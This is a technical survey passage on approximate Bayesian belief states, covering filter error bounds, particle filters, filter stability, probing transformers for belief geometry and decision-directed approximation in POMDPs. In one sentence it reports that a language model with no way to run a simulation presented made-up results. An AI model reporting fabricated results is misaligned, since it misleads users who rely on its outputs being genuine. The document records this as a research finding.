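| Moment | Exact belief | Approximate belief | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.120 |
| After an alarm (probability 0.644) | 0.919 | 0.8 | 0.054 |
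| After a silence (probability 0.356) | 0.416 | 0.2 | 0.121 |
| After an alarm and the transition | 0.835 | 0.74 | 0.026 |
| After a silence and the transition | 0.433 | 0.26 | 0.070 |

A silence leaves the divergence slightly higher than before, but the average over both outcomes falls from 0.120 to 0.078. *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour) shows that if the agent has the right observation probabilities, the expected divergence between the beliefs drops by exactly the divergence between their forecasts. Here the forecasts are 0.644 and 0.5, and their divergence is 0.042 nats. Because a divergence is never negative, an observation cannot make the belief worse on average, and it improves the belief only to the extent that the belief's forecasts were wrong.

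The transition then roughly halves the average divergence. One way to simulate the machine's transition is to toss a fair coin for its new condition with probability 0.2, and otherwise leave it alone. Whenever the coin decides, the old belief makes no difference, so two beliefs can stay apart only in the other 80% of cases. Boyen and Koller extend this idea to any transition table. Their mixing rate is

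$$\gamma=\min_{h_1,h_2}\sum_{h'}\min\big(P(h'\mid h_1),\,P(h'\mid h_2)\big)$$

which is the probability that the next state is guaranteed to have in common, whatever the two starting states. For the machine, it is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. They prove that a transition multiplies the KL divergence between two beliefs by at most 1 − γ.

Suppose each projection adds at most ε to the divergence from the exact belief state. The expected divergence is then at most ε after one step, ε + (1 − γ)ε after two, and ε/γ after any number of steps. With ε = 0.01 nats and γ = 0.2, the bound is 0.01 after one step, 0.018 after two and 0.024 after three, and it stays below 0.05. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected total variation distance is then at most 0.16.

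An agent can check that its errors are small enough without knowing the exact belief state. If no projection lowers the probability of any state by more than about 1%, ε is at most 0.01. The bound holds on average over histories, so an unlikely run of observations can push the error well above it. But the contraction applies however large the error is, so these larger errors also shrink over time.

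The argument depends on measuring error by KL divergence. González, Akyıldız and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification* that an observation can raise the expected total variation distance, to at most twice the original distance. Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms, each with a desk and a door. The exact belief gives 0.4 to the first desk, 0.1 to the first door and 0.5 to the second desk. An approximate belief puts the 0.1 on the second door instead, so the distance is 0.1. If a sensor reveals which room the robot is in, the distance rises to 0.2 in the first room and 0.167 in the second.

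### Many parts and slow change

The bound is only useful if the world mixes quickly. If the machine keeps its condition with probability 0.999 instead of 0.9, γ is 0.002 and the bound for the same errors is 5 nats. Always assigning probability one half to each of the machine's two states gives a belief within 0.69 nats of any correct one, so a bound of 5 nats guarantees nothing. If the hidden state never changes, as with the unknown bias of a coin, γ is zero and there is no bound.

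A large system can have a tiny mixing rate even if every part mixes well. If a factory has thirty independent machines, each with a mixing rate of 0.2, the factory's rate is at most about one in a million. Two such factories, one with every machine working and the other with every machine faulty, are unlikely to look alike one step later, because many machines would have to change at once.

Boyen and Koller found that the rate recovers if the approximate belief state treats the machines as independent, even if they are dependent in the exact one. If the machines do not affect one another, the rate is 0.2 again. If each part depends on at most *r* parts and influences at most *q*, counting itself, the rate is at least (γ/*r*)^*q*, where γ is now the lowest rate of any single part. In a row of machines that each interact with their two neighbours, *r* and *q* are both 3. With γ = 0.2, this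 lower bound is about 0.0003, so the guaranteed limit on the error is over 3,000 times the error of one projection.

The filter did far better than this in practice. Boyen and Koller tested it on a model of freeway traffic with ten hidden variables, which they split into two groups of five. Under their theory, the total error could reach 25 million times that of a single projection. In a simulation of 1,000 steps, the error averaged 0.0007 nats, with occasional spikes up to 0.065, and did not grow over time. Each step took 0.11 seconds instead of 1.72. The average error rose to 0.13 nats when they split the variables into three groups without regard to which ones interacted.

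They also found that the average error was usually much lower with observations than without, although their theorem does not account for this reduction. Even-Dar and colleagues do account for it. Their "value of observation" is the smallest possible ratio of the gap between two forecasts to the gap between the beliefs behind them. It is 1 if each observation reveals the hidden state, 0 if observations reveal nothing, and 0.6 for the machine and its alarm. Their filter also mixes a little of the uniform distribution into its belief at every step, so that no state's probability becomes too small to recover.

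If the value of observation is above zero, their filter's error stays bounded even if the hidden state never changes. But the guarantee is much weaker than Boyen and Koller's, because the bound grows with the square root of the error in the agent's model. For a two-state world with a value of observation of 0.6, the bound allows a divergence of about 0.15 nats when the error in the transition probabilities is only a millionth of a nat. Errors are most dangerous when the hidden state changes slowly and the observations carry little information about it, because little then corrects the belief.

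### Particle filters and their collapse

A particle filter represents a belief as a sample of *N* possible hidden states, called particles. It first moves each particle at random according to the transition probabilities, then weights each one by the likelihood of the new observation. It then resamples, drawing *N* new particles in proportion to the weights.

With 1,000 particles and even odds that the machine is faulty, about 500 particles are faulty. After an alarm, each faulty particle has a weight of 0.8 and each sound particle a weight of 0.2, so about 800 of the resampled particles are faulty. The transition repairs about 80 of these and breaks about 20 of the sound ones, leaving about 740 faulty. The exact filter's belief that the machine is faulty is then 0.74.

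The typical error of a particle filter with *N* particles is proportional to 1/√*N*. Rebeschini and van Handel (2015), in *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?*, explain that the simplest analysis gives an error bound that grows exponentially over time. If the hidden process mixes well enough, the effect of old sampling errors fades, and the same bound holds at every step.

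The number of particles needed can still be enormous. Suppose every machine in the factory has its own alarm and starts with even odds of a fault. A particle's weight is then a product with one factor for each machine, and it varies greatly from particle to particle. By a standard formula, *N* weighted particles are equivalent to only *N*/1.36^*k* unweighted ones for *k* machines. With 30 machines, a million particles are equivalent to about 100. With 100 machines, they are equivalent to less than one, so a handful of particles carry nearly all the weight and the filter has in effect stopped representing uncertainty.

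Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, proved that the largest weight tends to one as such a system grows, unless the number of particles grows at least exponentially in the cube root of the number of dimensions. In simulations reported in *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008), a particle filter needed at least 10^11 particles for 200 independent Gaussian quantities, each measured with some noise, whereas weather models have around ten million dimensions.

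The number of particles required depends more on the variance of the observations' log likelihood than on the number of hidden variables. According to *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering*, it grows exponentially with that variance. A particle filter's weights would therefore not collapse for a factory with 1,000 machines but only three alarms.

Rebeschini and van Handel avoid the collapse by dividing the system into blocks and weighting each block's particles only by that block's observations. With blocks of five machines, a million particles are equivalent to about 215,000 in each block. They prove that their error bound does not depend on the number of blocks or steps. The bound has one term from ignoring correlations between blocks, which shrinks exponentially with distance from the block's edge. The other term comes from sampling, and it grows exponentially with the size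 of the block but shrinks as 1/√*N*.

The result requires the parts to interact weakly and change randomly enough. Past a certain threshold, distant parts can remain correlated, and the method is no longer justified. The error bound also shrinks slowly as particles are added, because errors at the edges of blocks dominate the average. For machines in a row, halving the bound on the average error requires squaring the number of particles. Rebeschini and van Handel call the theorem a proof of concept, although the method worked quite well in their simple simulations even with a separate block for each location.

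They measure errors within one block at a time, and some local measure like this seems unavoidable for large systems. If beliefs about 1,000 independent machines are each 0.01 nats from the exact ones, the divergence for the whole factory is 10 nats. The agent's joint belief is then far from the exact one, even though its belief about each machine is almost as accurate as the exact filter's.

Blocks do not help if the hidden state evolves deterministically. A particle filter for the pseudorandom generator could start with a million random seeds, but each observed bit would eliminate about half of them. After about 20 bits none would be left, and the deterministic transition would not create new ones.

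### Forgetting a wrong starting belief

The exact filter is stable if the beliefs of an agent that runs it with the wrong prior approach those of an agent with the right prior. A counterexample due to Kaijser shows that the filter can be unstable even when the effect of the hidden process's starting state fades over time.

Mehta (2026), in *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models*, describes a process with four states, numbered 1 to 4 around a circle. At each step, the process stays where it is or moves one place clockwise, with equal probability. The observer sees only whether the current state is odd or even. Over time, the process becomes equally likely to be in any state. But each move switches between odd and even, so the observer sees every move and can follow the process perfectly from any assumed starting point. If one observer starts with odds of 9 to 1 on state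 1 over state 3, and another starts with the reverse odds, both keep their odds as the two possible states move around the circle. The total variation distance between their beliefs is therefore 0.8 at every step.

Mehta proves that any one of three conditions makes the filter stable when there are finitely many states and observations, provided the two priors give positive probability to the same states:

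- The hidden process forgets its starting state, and every observation is possible in every state.
- The model is observable, meaning that no two different priors imply the same probabilities for all sequences of observations.
- The model is detectable, meaning that the transitions wipe out any difference between beliefs that observations cannot reveal, and again every observation is possible in every state.

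A machine that never changes condition satisfies the second condition, because its alarm is more likely to sound when it is faulty. The exact filter therefore recovers from a wrong prior even though γ is zero. In the circle example, a sensor that occasionally confuses odd and even restores stability, because the observer eventually loses count of the moves.

Less is known about continuous states. *Large-time behavior and accuracy of the Mean-Field Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026) notes that detectability was known to ensure stability only for finite state spaces and for the linear-Gaussian model. *A PDE approach to quantitative asymptotic stability of the optimal filter* (2026) covers quantitative stability in linear detectable models.

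Stability concerns a single error at the start, but an approximate agent keeps making new ones. González and colleagues bound the long-run effect of a wrong transition model. Suppose the model adds at most ε to the total variation distance at each step, and prediction and observation together multiply the expected distance by at most *C*, which is below one. If observations never raise the distance on average, the expected distance is at most ε/(1 − *C*) in the long run. For example, the bound is 0.05 when ε = 0.01 and *C* = 0.8. Informative observations can bring *C* below one even if transitions alone do not bring beliefs closer together.

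### Different beliefs with identical forecasts

The two observers of the circle disagree about the hidden state forever, but both always give odd and even a probability of one half, because opposite states lead to the same distribution of future observations.

For a simpler case with the same feature, suppose the machine has a serial number that has no effect on the alarm. The reference model assigns probability 1 to the number being odd, and an agent is certain that it is even. The total variation distance between the agent's belief state and the exact one is then 1, the maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite. Yet all the agent's forecasts are exactly right, so no observation will ever correct its belief.

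Close beliefs always produce close forecasts, because the total variation distance between two forecasts, for any stretch of future observations, is at most the distance between the beliefs behind them. Closeness of belief states is therefore a stricter standard than closeness of forecasts, but it also requires agreement on things that don't affect prediction. The agent with the wrong serial number, for example, updates perfectly and fails the belief standard only because of its prior.

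The natural repair is to compare only what the beliefs imply about future observations. Let *P*_b be the distribution over the next *n* observations for an agent that starts from belief *b* and predicts exactly from then on. The repaired distance between *b* and *b̂* is

$$d(b,\hat b)=\sup_{n}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(P_b(o_1,\dots,o_n),\;P_{\hat b}(o_1,\dots,o_n)\big)$$

where TV is the total variation distance. This is zero for the serial number and for the two observers of the circle. For beliefs of 0.74 and 0.5 in a fault, the distributions differ by 0.144 for the next observation and by 0.155 for the next three together. They never differ by as much as 0.24, the distance between the beliefs.

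The comparison has to cover the whole future. The agent that forgets a random bit hundreds of steps before needing it still forecasts perfectly until that point, but its repaired distance from the exact filter rises to 0.5 as soon as it forgets. A finite horizon is enough to check whether the distance is zero. Mehta shows that if two beliefs in a model with *d* hidden states agree about the next *d* − 1 observations, they agree about all later ones.

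The repair ignores differences that observations cannot reveal, which is a mistake if those differences matter for something else. For example, if the manufacturer recalls all machines with even serial numbers, an agent that is wrong about a machine's serial number may scrap a good machine.

### Holding a belief without keeping it up to date

This standard rules out many predictors, even in its repaired form. An agent that always assigns probability one half to a fault is on average more than 0.12 nats from the exact belief state, so it fails a standard of 0.05 nats. Bounded agents can meet the standard in worlds that mix quickly and whose parts interact weakly, and sometimes in worlds that barely mix but have informative observations. They cannot meet it for the pseudorandom generator, because a nearly correct belief about its seed would give nearly correct forecasts, which bounded agents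 cannot make.

An agent can have nearly correct beliefs, and so meet the standard, without computing each belief from the previous one. Suppose that at each step an agent starts from even odds and runs the filter over only the last 12 observations. Even odds are at most 0.69 nats from the exact belief, and 12 transitions multiply this by at most 0.8^12, or 0.069, so the agent's expected error is below 0.05 nats. The agent could even look up its beliefs in a table with 4,096 rows, one for each possible sequence of 12 observations. The mixing that keeps errors from accumulating also makes a long memory unnecessary. *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces* (Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel, 2025) similarly uses filter stability to justify choosing actions from a short window of observations.

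The standard also requires a distribution to compare with the exact belief state. The designer of a Boyen–Koller filter or a particle filter specifies which numbers are probabilities and what they are probabilities of. No such specification comes with a brain or a trained neural network, so researchers must find a map from its internal states to distributions before they can measure any distance.

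## Looking for a belief state inside trained networks

A neural network trained only to predict has no labels showing what its internal activations represent. To look for a belief state in them, researchers train the network on data from a hidden Markov model they chose, so that they can compute the exact belief state after any history. They then run many histories through the network, record its activations, and fit a map, called a probe, from the activations to the exact belief states. If the probe is also accurate on histories not used to fit it, the activations contain the belief state in a form that the probe can extract.

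### The first result for transformers

Shai and colleagues were the first to do this for transformers, in 2024. Their main test process has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The beliefs produced by all possible token histories form a fractal in this triangle, a pattern with similar structure at ever smaller scales.

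The network had four layers and read at most ten tokens. Its residual stream, the list of numbers a transformer passes from layer to layer at each position in the text, contained 64 numbers. The probe was linear, so it calculated each of the three probabilities as a weighted sum of those 64 numbers plus a constant. It had 195 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorise the beliefs for all 88,572 histories of up to ten tokens. It still reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so the decoded beliefs were typically off by about 0.02.

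Shai and colleagues checked this result in several ways. The probe's error fell during training, along with the network's log loss. The error hardly changed when they fitted the probe on a random 20% of the histories and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each history was paired with the wrong one, the probe placed every history near the centre of the triangle.

In this process, however, the forecast for the next token determines the belief, so the probe might have been reading only the forecast. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely followed the distances between the exact beliefs, with an R²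 (the share of the variance explained) of 0.95. For distances between next-bit forecasts, R² was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept information that is useful only for later predictions. No single layer contained the full belief, so the probe needed the activations of all the layers together.

A near-optimal predictor has to keep this information in some form, but not necessarily a linear one. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the exclusive-or process perfectly without representing the belief linearly. A failed linear probe therefore does not show that the information is missing.

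### Adding up the evidence in parallel

The exact filter computes each belief from the previous one. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, and its attention heads can only add up contributions from earlier positions, with weights that are never negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked how a transformer with a single layer gets around this. They found that attention first computes an approximation that treats each token as separate evidence:

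$$\hat b_t(h)=\pi(h)+\sum_{n=0}^{t-1}\big[P(h_t=h\mid o_{t-n})-\pi(h)\big]$$

Here π is the belief before any observations. Each term in the sum is the correction that someone would make after seeing only the token from *n* steps ago. In the machine example, a single alarm raises the belief in a fault from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3 that shrinks by a fifth at every later step. A silence gives the same corrections with the opposite sign.

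| Observations so far | Exact belief in a fault | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Alarm, silence | 0.416 | 0.440 |
| Alarm, alarm | 0.919 | 1.040 |
| Alarm, alarm, alarm | 0.953 | 1.232 |

The sum overshoots when observations agree, because a second alarm should change the belief less than the first did. It can exceed 1, so it is not always a valid probability. In the trained networks, the rest of the layer, which works on each position separately, then adjusts the result to closely match the exact beliefs.

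Piotrowski and colleagues measured this mainly with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. The method does not use the exact beliefs, so the shapes it revealed did not come from fitting the activations to them, although the researchers sometimes rotated the shapes slightly. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the exact one and had the shape the formula predicted. The match was close when each hidden state emitted its own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually worsened outside that range. The theory also correctly predicted that attention to a token would fall exponentially with its distance.

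The architecture also limits which beliefs a network can represent. If a machine switched between working and faulty at nine steps out of ten, an alarm would be evidence of a fault now but against one at the next step, so the corrections would alternate in sign. A single attention head cannot produce alternating corrections because its attention weights cannot be negative. On processes of this kind, networks with one head made worse forecasts, measured by KL divergence from the optimal ones, and their final representations had the wrong shape. Networks with two heads learned to use one for positive corrections and the other for negative ones.

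### Separate beliefs about separate parts

A belief state about many parts is usually too large to store in full. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks instead store a separate belief about each part. They ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, with nothing to indicate that the token had parts. A joint belief about all five processes takes 242 numbers to store, while five separate beliefs take ten.

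After training, 11 directions accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's activations. Exact joint beliefs would have required 135 directions, while separate beliefs about each part required ten. The network's residual stream had 120 dimensions, too few for exact joint beliefs, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so lack of space does not explain why the network represented the parts separately. The directions for different parts were close to perpendicular.

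Since these processes were independent, keeping a separate belief about each lost no information. The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An unlikely token now suggests noise, which affects what the observer should believe about all five parts, so the exact beliefs about them become correlated. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though this made their forecasts worse. They stayed there if there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded into further dimensions and their forecasts improved. Early in training, then, they made the same approximation as the Boyen–Koller filter, although no designer had chosen the groups.

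The evidence here consists of linear regressions, counts of dimensions and overlaps between directions. In these processes, the forecast for a part's next output determines the belief about that part, so the experiments cannot distinguish beliefs from forecasts, as experiments on the exclusive-or process can. Two of the five processes have no hidden Markov model with finitely many states, so their predictive summaries are not distributions over a finite list of hidden states. The network represented these summaries too. This suggests that training leads networks to represent whatever summary predicts the future, which is a belief state in the narrow sense only for some processes.

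*Beliefs in feedback* trained transformers on pairs of simulated agents, with each agent's output serving as the other's input. If the observer's initial beliefs about the two agents are independent, they stay independent, because the observer sees everything the agents exchange. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992 on held-out sequences. The networks closely approximated the exact filter, with an average log loss within a few thousandths of a nat of the filter's.

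For five agents passing messages around a ring, a joint belief about all of them takes 59,048 numbers, while separate beliefs about each take 40 in total. The network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, and the dimensions the network used closely matched those of separate beliefs. When the experimenters hid one agent's outputs in a different process with two agents, the exact belief could no longer be split into separate beliefs, and its dimension rose from 8 to about 22. The networks' activations also spread from 16 dimensions to 27 on average.

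### A recording would pass too

The main objection to this evidence is that a network that only stored its observations would also pass, if the probe were strong enough to do the inference itself. Linear probes partly answer this objection, since they are too simple to run a filter. But in small worlds, a linear function of the observations may already be close to the exact belief. For the machine and its alarm, a weighted sum of past alarms and silences, with less weight on older ones, accounts for about 97% of the variance in the exact belief, so a linear probe on the stored observations would have an R² of about 0.97. The exclusive-or process is a better test, because no weighted sum of two bits gives their exclusive-or.

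Untrained networks provide a baseline. In one version of the experiment with two agents, linear probes on a network with random weights had an R² of at least 0.83 for both agents. Training raised this to at least 0.998, so the unexplained variance fell from as much as 17% to 0.2% or less. This improvement is much better evidence of a learned belief state than the final R² alone. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) includes a comparison with an untrained transformer in a benchmark, and also requires any proposed set of internal states to capture the transitions in held-out data.

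Fitting probes to shuffled beliefs addresses a different worry, that a probe would find the expected pattern in any data. A network that only records its inputs would also pass this test, because shuffling breaks the link between the recorded inputs and the beliefs. In the two-agent experiments, probes fitted to shuffled beliefs explained almost nothing even before network training, when probes fitted to the correct beliefs already worked fairly well.

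### Editing the belief

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test for this, researchers change the part of the activations that represents the belief and check whether the forecasts change as Bayes' rule implies. *Beliefs in feedback* replaced the belief about one agent in the network's final layer with one from a different sequence, leaving the belief about the other agent unchanged. It then compared the network's new forecast with that of a Bayesian who held the combined beliefs. In the main experiment, the edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original forecast and the Bayesian one.

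They also inserted mixtures of two beliefs, and the network's forecasts stayed close to the Bayesian ones as the mixture shifted from one belief to the other. In general, no history leads to these mixtures, so at least in this last stage the network was not simply looking up a forecast for each history.

The edits did not work for every process. In the two setups that included a particular two-state process, the edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases. In the fourth, the edited forecast was further from the target than the unedited one, and the cause is unknown. The experimenters also could not write a new belief simply by running the probe in reverse. Probes sometimes read directions that correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output, so even a very accurate probe does not show that the network uses what the probe reads.

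The belief determines the next forecast, so editing the belief tends to change the forecast too. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this problem in language models by shifting the belief in directions that leave the next-token forecast unchanged. These shifts still have a distinctive effect on the models' later representations.

None of this shows that a network computes its new belief from its old one. The edits to the final layer test only how the network turns a belief into a forecast. A test of updating would edit the belief at one step and compare the network's forecasts several steps later with those of a filter that started from the edited belief. This is difficult in a transformer, because later positions can still attend to the original tokens and recompute the belief from them.

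### Beliefs recovered from generated sequences

Predictive Monte Carlo estimates a network's beliefs from its forecasts, without access to its activations. Aswadi and colleagues applied it to transformers in July 2026. Suppose a network was trained on coin sequences in which every bias was equally likely. To estimate its beliefs about a coin that has landed heads 5 times in 32 tosses, the method gives the network those tosses and has it generate a long continuation by sampling from its own forecasts. The fraction of heads in the completed sequence is one sample of the coin's bias. Repeating this many times gives the network's implicit posterior distribution. Starting from an empty prompt gives its implicit prior.

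The method works because the network's early random outputs affect its later forecasts, so each continuation settles on its own frequency of heads. In this example, the samples closely matched the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. A predictor that always forecasts one half gives the same forecast for the first toss as one with a uniform prior, but its continuations would all have frequencies close to one half, while the uniform prior would produce frequencies spread between zero and one.

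Aswadi and colleagues give an example in which even a forecast after some data can hide the difference. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of two inputs plus noise, with unknown weights. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. If the prior is a bell curve for each weight, the posterior has a single peak, with both weights at about one half. If the prior instead expects some weights to be zero, it is likely that one weight is about 1 and the other about 0, but either could be the larger one, so the average for each is still one half.

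If the inputs are now 1 and −1, both posteriors predict an average output of 0. Under the first, outputs near 0 are the most likely, while under the second, the output is likely to be near 1 or −1. Comparing only the average predictions would miss this difference. Comparing the full distributions would reveal it here, but for coins and other processes with a fixed list of outcomes, even the full next-step forecast depends only on the posterior's mean.

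The recovered posteriors also showed what the networks had learned about their training tasks. Networks trained on a few tasks had posteriors like those of a Bayesian who knew the exact list of those tasks. With more tasks, the posteriors moved towards those of a Bayesian who considered every task of that type possible, even though knowing the list would still have given better predictions on the training tasks. For one type of task, drawing coloured balls from urns, this shift was visible in the posteriors but not in the forecasts for prompts of the same length.

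In a regression task with only eight training tasks, the samples after an unfamiliar prompt matched neither Bayesian. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network differed from both or the method had failed. The method requires the network's generated sequences to be exchangeable, or to satisfy a similar condition for Markov chains, and either condition is hard to verify. It also recovers beliefs only about fixed quantities. For example, the long-run frequency of alarms gives no information about whether the machine is faulty now.

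Aswadi and colleagues take the match with both prior and posterior to indicate that the network encodes the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. This is right if the claim is only about the network's behaviour, but a look-up table with the same forecasts would match the prior and posterior equally well.

### Posteriors that language models state

A language model can also report a posterior when asked. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave models the prior, all the relevant probabilities and the results so far, then asked them to state the probability of each class and choose the next experiment. They scored each answer by the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the stated one.

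When models had to answer without reasoning first, the probability they gave to the correct class by the end was on average over 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian's performance throughout.

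In a harder version, no simple formula gave the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation, but it had no way to run one and reported made-up results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its divergence fell almost to zero. Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

The language models calculated these posteriors explicitly from a model of the world in the prompt. This shows that language models can carry out Bayesian inference as a task, but not that their ordinary next-token forecasts depend on a belief state. Their answers may also not reflect a stable belief. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, the models they tested usually broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the cases. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case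 out of 30.

### From small processes to rich worlds

Researchers need the exact belief states to fit a probe, so they have worked almost entirely with processes for which exact filtering takes little computation. The hardness results do not apply to these processes, and a network can come close to the exact filter. The results show that training on prediction alone can produce a readable, nearly exact belief state, but not what a network does when it cannot compute one.

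A network trained on data from a rich world certainly cannot store a full belief state. Even the belief state for the factory with thirty interacting machines would not fit in a residual stream. Shai and colleagues conclude that belief states for board games and natural language must likewise be compressed. Separate beliefs about each part are a plausible form of compression, since the networks in the experiments tended to learn them even with plenty of room for the full belief state. But those networks could use more dimensions later if separate beliefs made their predictions too inaccurate. In a rich world there may be no room for the extra dimensions, and the network would have to keep some correlations and drop others.

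A world can also be divided into parts in more than one way. *Beliefs in feedback* includes a proof that any process with two streams of observations can arise from two agents that influence each other. Finding separate beliefs in a language model would therefore first require a good guess about which parts the model uses, and nobody has exact beliefs about ordinary text to check that guess against.

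*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) partly avoids this problem by hiding a variable with eight possible values in realistic text. A linear probe on the trained model recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief about this variable. In a control model, the probe fitted the beliefs poorly but still identified the current value more often than chance. Identifying the value is therefore weaker evidence of a belief state than fitting the whole distribution. The experiment tests only the model's beliefs about the planted variable, not its beliefs about the rest of the text.

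In some worlds, the exact belief state is too large for a network to represent but small enough for researchers to compute. A row of twelve interacting machines has 4,096 joint states, so a computer can run the exact filter with about 17 million multiplications per step. A network with a residual stream of 100 numbers could represent each machine's fault probability and some of the correlations between machines, but not the whole belief. Probing such a network would show which correlations it represents, and researchers could then measure how much omitting the others worsens its forecasts.

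## Closeness of decisions

An agent that cannot store every correlation in its belief state has to drop some, and which ones it can safely drop depends on how it uses its beliefs. If it uses them to choose actions, we can call it approximately Bayesian when its choices yield nearly as much reward as the best choices based on the exact belief state.

Suppose an engineer has to decide, right after the first observation, whether to repair the machine. A repair costs 3 and running a faulty machine costs 10, so a repair is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above 0.3. Starting from even odds, the exact belief is 0.8 after an alarm and 0.2 after a silence, so the best policy is to repair only after an alarm, at an average cost of 2.5. An engineer whose beliefs are 0.4 after an alarm and 0.29 after a silence makes the same choices and has the same average cost. An engineer who ignores the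 alarm still believes a fault has probability 0.5 and always repairs, which costs 3, or 0.5 more than the best policy.

In general, let *u*(*a*, *h*) be the payoff from action *a* in hidden state *h*. If *a* is the best action under the exact belief *b*, and the agent's approximate belief leads it to choose *â*, its expected loss is

$$L=\sum_h b(h)\,\big[u(a,h)-u(\hat a,h)\big]$$

The loss is zero when both beliefs favour the same action. When they favour different actions, the loss in the repair example is ten times the distance between the exact belief and 0.3, so it cannot exceed ten times the error in the belief.

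Many decisions also affect what happens next. The standard model for these is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a hidden Markov model in which actions influence the transitions and earn rewards. The criterion then compares total rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

### Large errors that cost nothing and small ones that cost a lot

Poupart and Boutilier (2000), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure of approximation error for an agent that has to act. In their example, a factory machine that may have a fault stamps four parts. The fault raises the probability that a part is faulty from 0.1 to 0.8 for each of parts 1 and 2, and from 0.05 to 0.1 for each of parts 3 and 4.

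The factory then processes or rejects the parts. It handles parts 1 and 2 separately. Processing either one earns 8 if it is sound and nothing if it is faulty, and rejecting it earns 4. The factory handles parts 3 and 4 together. Processing the pair earns 16 if both are sound and 8 if only one is, but if both are faulty they wreck a machine at a cost of 2,000. Rejecting the pair earns 3.3.

If the stamping machine has a 50% chance of being faulty, parts 1 and 2 are strongly correlated, while parts 3 and 4 are almost independent. The table shows what happens if the agent treats each pair as independent.

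| | Parts 1 and 2 | Parts 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability that both are faulty | 0.325 | 0.00625 |
| Probability if the agent assumes independence | 0.2025 | 0.005625 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.127 | 0.00004 |
| Expected payoff lost | 0 | 1.0 |

For parts 1 and 2, the error is large but doesn't change the decisions, because each decision depends only on that part's own chance of being faulty, which is 0.45 with or without the error. Processing either part earns 4.4 on average, compared with 4 for rejecting it.

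For parts 3 and 4, the divergence is over 3,000 times smaller, but it changes the decision. Processing the pair is worth 2.3 on average, while rejecting it earns 3.3. An agent that assumes independence values processing at 3.55, so it wrongly processes the pair.

An agent that could keep only one of the two correlations would keep the wrong one if it chose by KL divergence. Poupart and Boutilier also drew 1,000 random probabilities for the machine's fault. Keeping only the correlation between parts 1 and 2 led to a suboptimal action in 520 of these cases, with an average loss of 0.69.

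Their alternative is to choose approximations by the effect on decisions. The designer first solves the POMDP, which yields a set of plans and the value of each plan in every hidden state. For each plan, the designer works out which other plans the agent could mistakenly switch to if it dropped certain correlations. The loss from a single approximation is at most the largest difference in value between a plan and one of these alternatives. A search then starts with no correlations and repeatedly adds the one that lowers this limit the most. In the factory, the search kept the correlation between the machine and part 3 until the machine had stamped part 4, and from then on only the correlation between parts 3 and 4, which was enough for the agent to act optimally.

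Poupart and Boutilier's follow-up, *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs*, explains geometrically why some errors are harmless. An error in the belief raises the probabilities of some states and lowers others. To find how this changes the relative appeal of two plans, we multiply each change in probability by the difference between the plans' values in that state and add the results. If the sum is zero, the error cannot make the agent prefer the wrong plan. For parts 1 and 2, assuming independence shifts the probability of each of the four combinations of sound and faulty by 0.1225, two up and two down, and the effects on the choice for part 1 cancel exactly. For parts 3 and 4, the shifts are only 0.000625 each, but one of them applies to the outcome that costs 2,000, and the sum is 1.25. Searching for errors that are nearly harmless in this sense was up to 100 times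 faster than the original search and led to decisions of similar quality.

The weakness of both methods is that the designer must solve the decision problem before working out which beliefs the agent needs. This can be harder than filtering. Poupart and Boutilier reply that the designer does this work once, in advance, while the agent has to update its beliefs at every step. The method therefore helps when the designer has much more computing time than the agent.

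### From belief errors to lost rewards

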